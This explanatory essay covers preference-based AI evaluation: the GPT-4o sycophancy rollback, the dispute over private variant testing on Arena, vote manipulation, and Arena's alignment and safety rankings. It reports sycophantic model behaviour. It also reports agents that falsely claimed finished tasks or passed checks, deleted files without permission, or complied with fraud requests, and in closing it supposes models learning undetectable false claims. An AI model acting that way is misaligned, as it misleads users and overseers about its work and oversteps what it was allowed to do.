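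Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old model. The measures, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, suggested that people liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

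By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realized that this was a mistake. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This case is harder to dismiss than the laboratory experiment because the people who liked the update were ChatGPT's own users, with their own prompts and needs, so better recruitment would not have helped. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to an encouraging reply about a reckless plan, then regret the plan a month later.

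OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before releases and could block a release because of a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. The promise to block releases seems the most important, because it keeps a good average rating from outweighing a serious fault. However, a few testers could overrule thousands of users because of personal taste. The company comparing two assistants could limit that risk by writing down beforehand which faults would stop a release, and by asking testers who feel uneasy to find examples that others can check.

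### Llama 4 and private testing on Arena

Public leaderboards create a strong incentive to select systems by their ratings. Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked on Arena, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the one Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version. It also changed its rules, saying Meta's interpretation of them had not matched what it expected of developers.

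Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard had wider problems. They examined about two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models less often than its rivals. They found that some developers were testing many unnamed variants on Arena and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google tested between January and March 2025.

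The two sides disagreed most sharply about how much this helps. The paper's simulation results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 Elo points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 from 20. Arena replied that such numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

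Arena's figure is about right for the effect of luck alone. If 50 identical variants each received 3,000 independent votes against equally strong opponents, each rating would have a standard error of about six points, and the highest rating would be about 14 points too high. Much larger gains require real differences between variants. Arena argues that finding the best of these is a legitimate use of a benchmark, which is true if "best" means the one Arena's voters prefer, but this doesn't help users if the chosen variant is merely the most agreeable.

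A small gain in points can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models scored between them. Arena correctly objected that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, around 20 points either way, but a developer who can publish whichever score is higher still benefits from that error.

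Arena also said that the advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The part due to luck does shrink, but if half the votes behind a rating were cast before the selection, about half of that part remains. On fairness, Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option, but those laboratories may have had fewer models to test.

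### Who gets the votes and prompts

Developers also get data from Arena, because a model that appears in more comparisons receives more prompts from visitors. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while all 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. Arena objected that an earlier calculation had left out models such as Llama and so had given open models only 8.8%. It put the correct figure at 40.9%. The later version of the paper lists open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and their combined share is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

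Arena and its critics, Singh and colleagues, still disagree about whether models get fair shares of the comparisons. Arena shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy using them. Singh and colleagues want it to favour the comparisons that would reduce uncertainty most, as Arena's founders once proposed. Their approach would produce a better measurement from the same number of votes, but fewer visitors might come back to vote if they saw weaker models more often.

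Access to the data matters if training on it raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in one model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a judge model, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That objection was reasonable in 2025, but in October 2026 Arena announced that training on five million of its own votes, combined with written criteria, had lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev is not a chatbot, and the written criteria may explain some of the gain, but the result makes it harder to doubt that training on Arena data can raise Arena scores.

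### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to state that every developer may test several variants. It also said it would mark retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing, of which it officially listed only 47 as retired. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes.

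The provisional label addresses luck only above the threshold, so a developer could test ten identical variants with 2,000 votes each and gain about 12 points by publishing the best, without receiving the label. Singh and colleagues asked for stricter rules, under which Arena would permanently publish every variant's score and allow perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena's policy is to publish results only for models that the public can use, which protects developers' unreleased work and keeps readers from having to sort through scores for models they can't use. Publishing only the number of variants tested would be a workable compromise, because readers could then estimate how much of a score might be luck.

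### How few votes can change a rank

Models near the top of a leaderboard often have similar scores, so a small number of votes can reorder them. Suppose two models are five Elo points apart after 3,000 votes each, and both win about half the time. The lower model would tie the higher one if 22 of its losses had been wins, or if it had 44 extra wins. Chance could easily produce a five-point gap, since the standard error of the difference is about nine points. With ten times as many votes, closing the same gap would take ten times as many changed votes.

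Arena publishes confidence intervals with its scores and shows models as tied when their intervals overlap enough. Readers who look only at which model ranks first miss that information.

Votes cast to favour a particular model distort its score more than random mistakes do, because they all shift it in the same direction. Hiding the models' names makes this kind of cheating harder but doesn't prevent it, since voters may recognise a model by its style. Someone who recognises the favoured model in most comparisons and votes for it, then votes normally in the rest, would still raise its score.

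The operator can discard votes from conversations in which a model reveals its name, limit how many votes each person casts, and check that accounts belong to different people. Chiang and colleagues' 2024 paper on Arena also proposed looking for visitors whose votes differ too much from earlier votes on the same models. Each defence has drawbacks. Identity checks discourage honest volunteers, and a filter for unusual votes may remove people with unusual tastes, much as the Dawid–Skene model gave less weight to the rater who liked short answers. The company faces less risk of manipulation because it chooses its own raters and decides which pairs of responses they compare.

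### A referee that sells to the players

Arena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. According to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, developers pay to test unreleased models on the same platform that produces the public rankings. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes, while Constantin reported ten million that month. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. When it announced the investment, Arena said that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role.

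AInauten's *The leaderboard “you can’t game,” funded by the companies it ranks* calls this an obvious conflict of interest. In Arena's defence, visitors cast the votes, the ranking software is public, and customers would have little reason to pay for scores that nobody trusted. But Arena decides how often each model appears, when to retire one and which statistical adjustments to apply by default, and these decisions affect rankings even when no votes are altered. The paid service also makes the earlier dispute more pressing, since a developer that buys more private tests has more variants to choose from. Arena could answer much of the criticism by letting outside auditors check whether it treats paying customers' models the same as others.

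### Ranking what voters can't see

Arena has also started to measure faults that preference votes can miss. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. On 8 October it launched the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents on real users' tasks. According to IT之家, the index measures whether a model takes actions the user didn't ask for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task.

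This needs a separate score because user votes can reward false claims of completion. Suppose two agents fail to run the checks a user asked for. One admits it, and the other reports that everything passed. A user who doesn't investigate will probably prefer the second, so training on that user's votes would reward the lie. Arena found that newer generations of models did better on the index, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

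Arena followed this on 3 December with a safety ranking of 15 open-weight agents, described in *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) from 凤凰网, another Chinese news site. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, including some for help with fraud and cyberattacks, and ran each model on each request five times in an isolated environment. Models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. A user who wanted help with fraud would presumably rate compliance as very helpful. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after using one of its tools, which a rater who read only the final answer would not see.

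These rankings cover some of what votes leave out, but developers can also select and train models on them. If a model learned to make false claims that the scoring system couldn't detect, its alignment score would rise along with its approval.
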